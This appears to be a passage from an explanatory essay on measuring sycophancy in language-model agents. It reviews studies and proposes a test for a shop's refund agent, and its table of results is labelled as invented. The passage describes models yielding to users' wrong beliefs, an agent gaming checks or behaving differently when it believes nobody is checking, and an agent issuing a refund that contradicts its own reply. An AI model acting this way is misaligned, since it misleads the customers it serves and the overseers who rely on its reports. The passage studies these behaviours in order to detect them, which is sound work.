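Some numbers also conflict. Jittham gives an average rise in truth-bias of 12.8 percentage points, but the six individual changes average 11.2. The reported changes of answer imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, not 6.3. GPT-4.1's results are especially hard to explain. It first called 92.5% of the reviews genuine, so at most 7.5% of its answers could have changed from "invented" to "genuine". It reportedly changed 15.5%, so at least 8% must have gone the other way. The share it called genuine should therefore have fallen, but the paper reports a rise to 96.5%.

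Other studies better support the general claim that pressure over several turns changes models' answers. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenged ten models on seven kinds of task. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but accuracy still fell because more of the original answers were right. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that all three models it tested were more sycophantic after several rounds of user opinion than after one.

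These studies give designers a reason to limit repeated objections that contain no new information. They don't show that access to tools makes a model more sycophantic. An agent may take a hundred steps without a user objecting, while a chatbot may face an objection in every turn.

### Rewards from programs and later outcomes

A program that checks answers doesn't reward agreement itself. If it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, agreeing with a false belief lowers the reward by 1. With the same optimisation strength of 5, agreement would fall from 50% to less than 1% on the questions the program covers. But most mathematics problems used in this kind of training don't include a user who insists on a wrong answer, so the reward may never affect sycophancy.

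Yao and colleagues provide an indirect test. Training for both Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 ended with verifiable rewards, mainly for mathematics and instructions that a program can check. In OLMo-2, the tendency to give in to a bare objection increased again at this last stage. The study wasn't designed to isolate the effect of the rewards, and its questions covered many other subjects. But it suggests that a model can learn from verifiable rewards without becoming better at keeping a right answer under pressure.

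To test whether verifiable rewards can reduce approval-seeking, a developer could train one model on problems that sometimes include a user's wrong suggestion, and an otherwise identical model on the same problems without the suggestions. The developer should compare the models mainly on questions from other subjects, because a model might do well on the training subjects by learning that users are usually wrong about mathematics.

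Feedback after the outcome would help when the person can't recognise a good answer immediately. For example, customers like the one who was wrong about the 30 days might prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time before they know the outcome, which makes d 0.2. If seeing the refund refused lowers this by only 10 points, to 45%, d becomes −0.2, and training at strength 5 reduces agreement to 27% instead of raising it to 73%.

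*RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) tested a version of this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rated the advice, in settings including shopping, restaurants and online courses. Models trained on this feedback served users' goals better than models trained on immediate feedback. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the study did not test feedback after real events. Simulated outcomes are much faster to obtain than real ones, but a poor simulation could hide the harm the evaluator needs to see.

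Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should offer an optional mode trained on longer-term results, such as reduced regret and progress towards a user's goals. They present no experiment, and acknowledge that these results are sparse, noisy and hard to attribute to a single conversation. When a record can settle a question, it seems better to use that record than to ask customers later how they feel.

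### A test for the shop's agent

The most useful test would change only whether the check is available and measure how much the agent's answers follow the user. None of the experiments above does exactly this, but their methods can be combined. For the shop, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect questions of three kinds. "Covered" questions have an answer that the new check can find, such as when the return period starts. "Uncovered" questions have a known answer that the check can't find, such as how long a battery should last. "Open" questions, such as which of two people behaved unfairly, have no agreed answer.
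2. Write several versions of each question with a known answer. In one, the user states no view. In another, she believes a particular wrong answer. In a third, the prompt mentions that answer without endorsing it. In a fourth, she believes the right answer.
3. After the agent replies, continue separate copies of the conversation with a bare objection, an objection that names another answer, and an objection that contains sound evidence. Record the results separately for replies that were right and wrong at first.
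4. Run everything with and without the check, using the same model version and a fresh conversation each time. Include a condition in which the agent calls a tool that returns true but irrelevant information, since extra steps alone could change its answers.
5. Save the tool calls and actions as well as the replies, and run at least part of the test through the interface that customers use.

The version that only mentions the wrong answer is important because, without it, the shop might mistake the effect of simple suggestion for a wish to please. Yao and colleagues found that a bare mention moved models from half as much to just as much as a professor's statement. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly found that, for short factual answers, naming an answer accounted for almost all of the effect, and the user's expressed disagreement added little.

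The saved actions matter because an agent can consult the wrong evidence. In one task from *AgentDecept* (2026), a user asks which trip has the fewest photos in emails from a particular person. The agent can count photos stored on the computer, but that doesn't show how many were attached to the emails. A report that says only "I checked" would not show which photos the agent counted.

If the check is used during training instead of while the agent works, the comparison should be between two models that differ only in whether their training included the check. Both should then take the test without it. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the model has changed or is just looking up the answer.

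### Calculating the effect

For questions with a known answer, let the approval effect be

A = P(named wrong answer | user believes it) − P(named wrong answer | prompt only mentions it)

The reduction due to the check is A without the check minus A with it. The table shows invented results for 300 covered and 300 uncovered questions:

| Questions | Check | Wrong answer when mentioned | Wrong answer when user believes it | Approval effect |
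|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Off | 14% | 34% | 20 points |
| Covered | On | 5% | 9% | 4 points |
| Uncovered | Off | 14% | 34% | 20 points |
| Uncovered | On | 14% | 33% | 19 points |

On covered questions, agreement with wrong users fell from 34% to 9%. The agent also gave the wrong answer less often when the user hadn't endorsed it, so 9 points of that drop came from better knowledge and the other 16 from a smaller approval effect.

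If we treat the four percentages as independent, the 95% margin for this reduction is about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real. The 1-point reduction on uncovered questions has a margin of about 9 points, so we can't rule out a modest benefit there. With 1,500 questions, the margin would be about 4 points. The percentages aren't independent, because the same questions appear in every condition, so the shop should calculate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their answers.

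The shop should also count wrong answers that don't match the user's view, which *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) calls independent errors. If agreement falls because the agent makes more of these errors, the check hasn't helped. Uncertain replies need their own category because a count of only right and wrong answers could miss a change from uncertainty to a wrong answer that matches the user's belief. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found this change in 56.1% of cases for Qwen and 39.8% for Doubao when reasoning was on.

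Open questions need a different calculation. The shop can describe a conflict twice, once as told by each person, and ask which of the two was more at fault. The agent has to blame one of them each time, so a lenient model can't clear both, as it could with the verdicts in Klem and Peters's test. The effect is the share of pairs in which the agent sides with both narrators, minus the share in which it sides against both. If these shares are 40% and 10%, the effect is 30 points. An agent that chose at random would side with both in 25% of pairs and against both in another 25%, for an effect of zero.

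To test responses to objections, the shop should compare how often the agent changes its answer after sound evidence and after a bare objection. Suppose that before the check is added, the agent changes 90% of its wrong answers when shown sound evidence and 40% of its right answers after a bare objection, and that afterwards these rates fall to 50% and 5%. The agent now gives in to bare objections much less often, but it also ignores half of the valid corrections, and the gap between the two rates has narrowed from 50 points to 45.

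*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) requires a model both to ignore pressure and to respond to evidence. These two goals can conflict, as the title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns.

A model can also look less sycophantic simply because it is more confident. Yao and colleagues measure how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, as a difference in log-probability. If the lead is 2 and the user's claim reduces it by 3, the answer changes. If another version starts with a lead of 4, the same reduction leaves its answer unchanged, even though the claim had just as much influence. Where the shop can read the model's probabilities, it should compare questions with similar starting leads. Otherwise, it can estimate confidence by asking each neutral question several times.

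### What would count as failure

The shop should set its thresholds before it sees the results. For example, it might require the approval effect on covered questions to fall by at least 10 points, with a margin of error that excludes zero. It could also require that the agent accept at least 85% of valid corrections, and that the effect on uncovered and open questions rise by no more than 3 points. The right numbers depend on how much harm a wrong answer can do.

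A check is also unnecessary if a much simpler measure works as well. In the study of Chinese models, an instruction against sycophancy raised the share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points for Qwen. The shop should test such an instruction alongside the check, especially if the check slows every answer.

If the agent agrees less on questions the check covers but just as much on others, the check works as a lookup and hasn't changed how the agent responds to people. It may still be worth having, but the shop should then make sure it covers common mistaken beliefs and require the agent to say when it couldn't check something.

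A rise in agreement on uncovered or open questions would be more worrying, because the agent may have learned during training to recognise which answers the check can inspect and to seek approval in the others, much as coding agents learn to satisfy visible tests. The shop can test for this by keeping some covered questions out of training, disabling the check on a random half of them without telling the agent, and comparing the answers. If agreement rises only when the agent has other reasons to think nobody is checking, the shop shouldn't rely on the agent's behaviour where there is no check.

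The test result may also look good while the agent's actions get worse. An agent could defend the correct return date in its reply and then issue the refund anyway to end the argument. The shop should compare each reply with the payment records and count any mismatch as a failure, even if the customer is happy.
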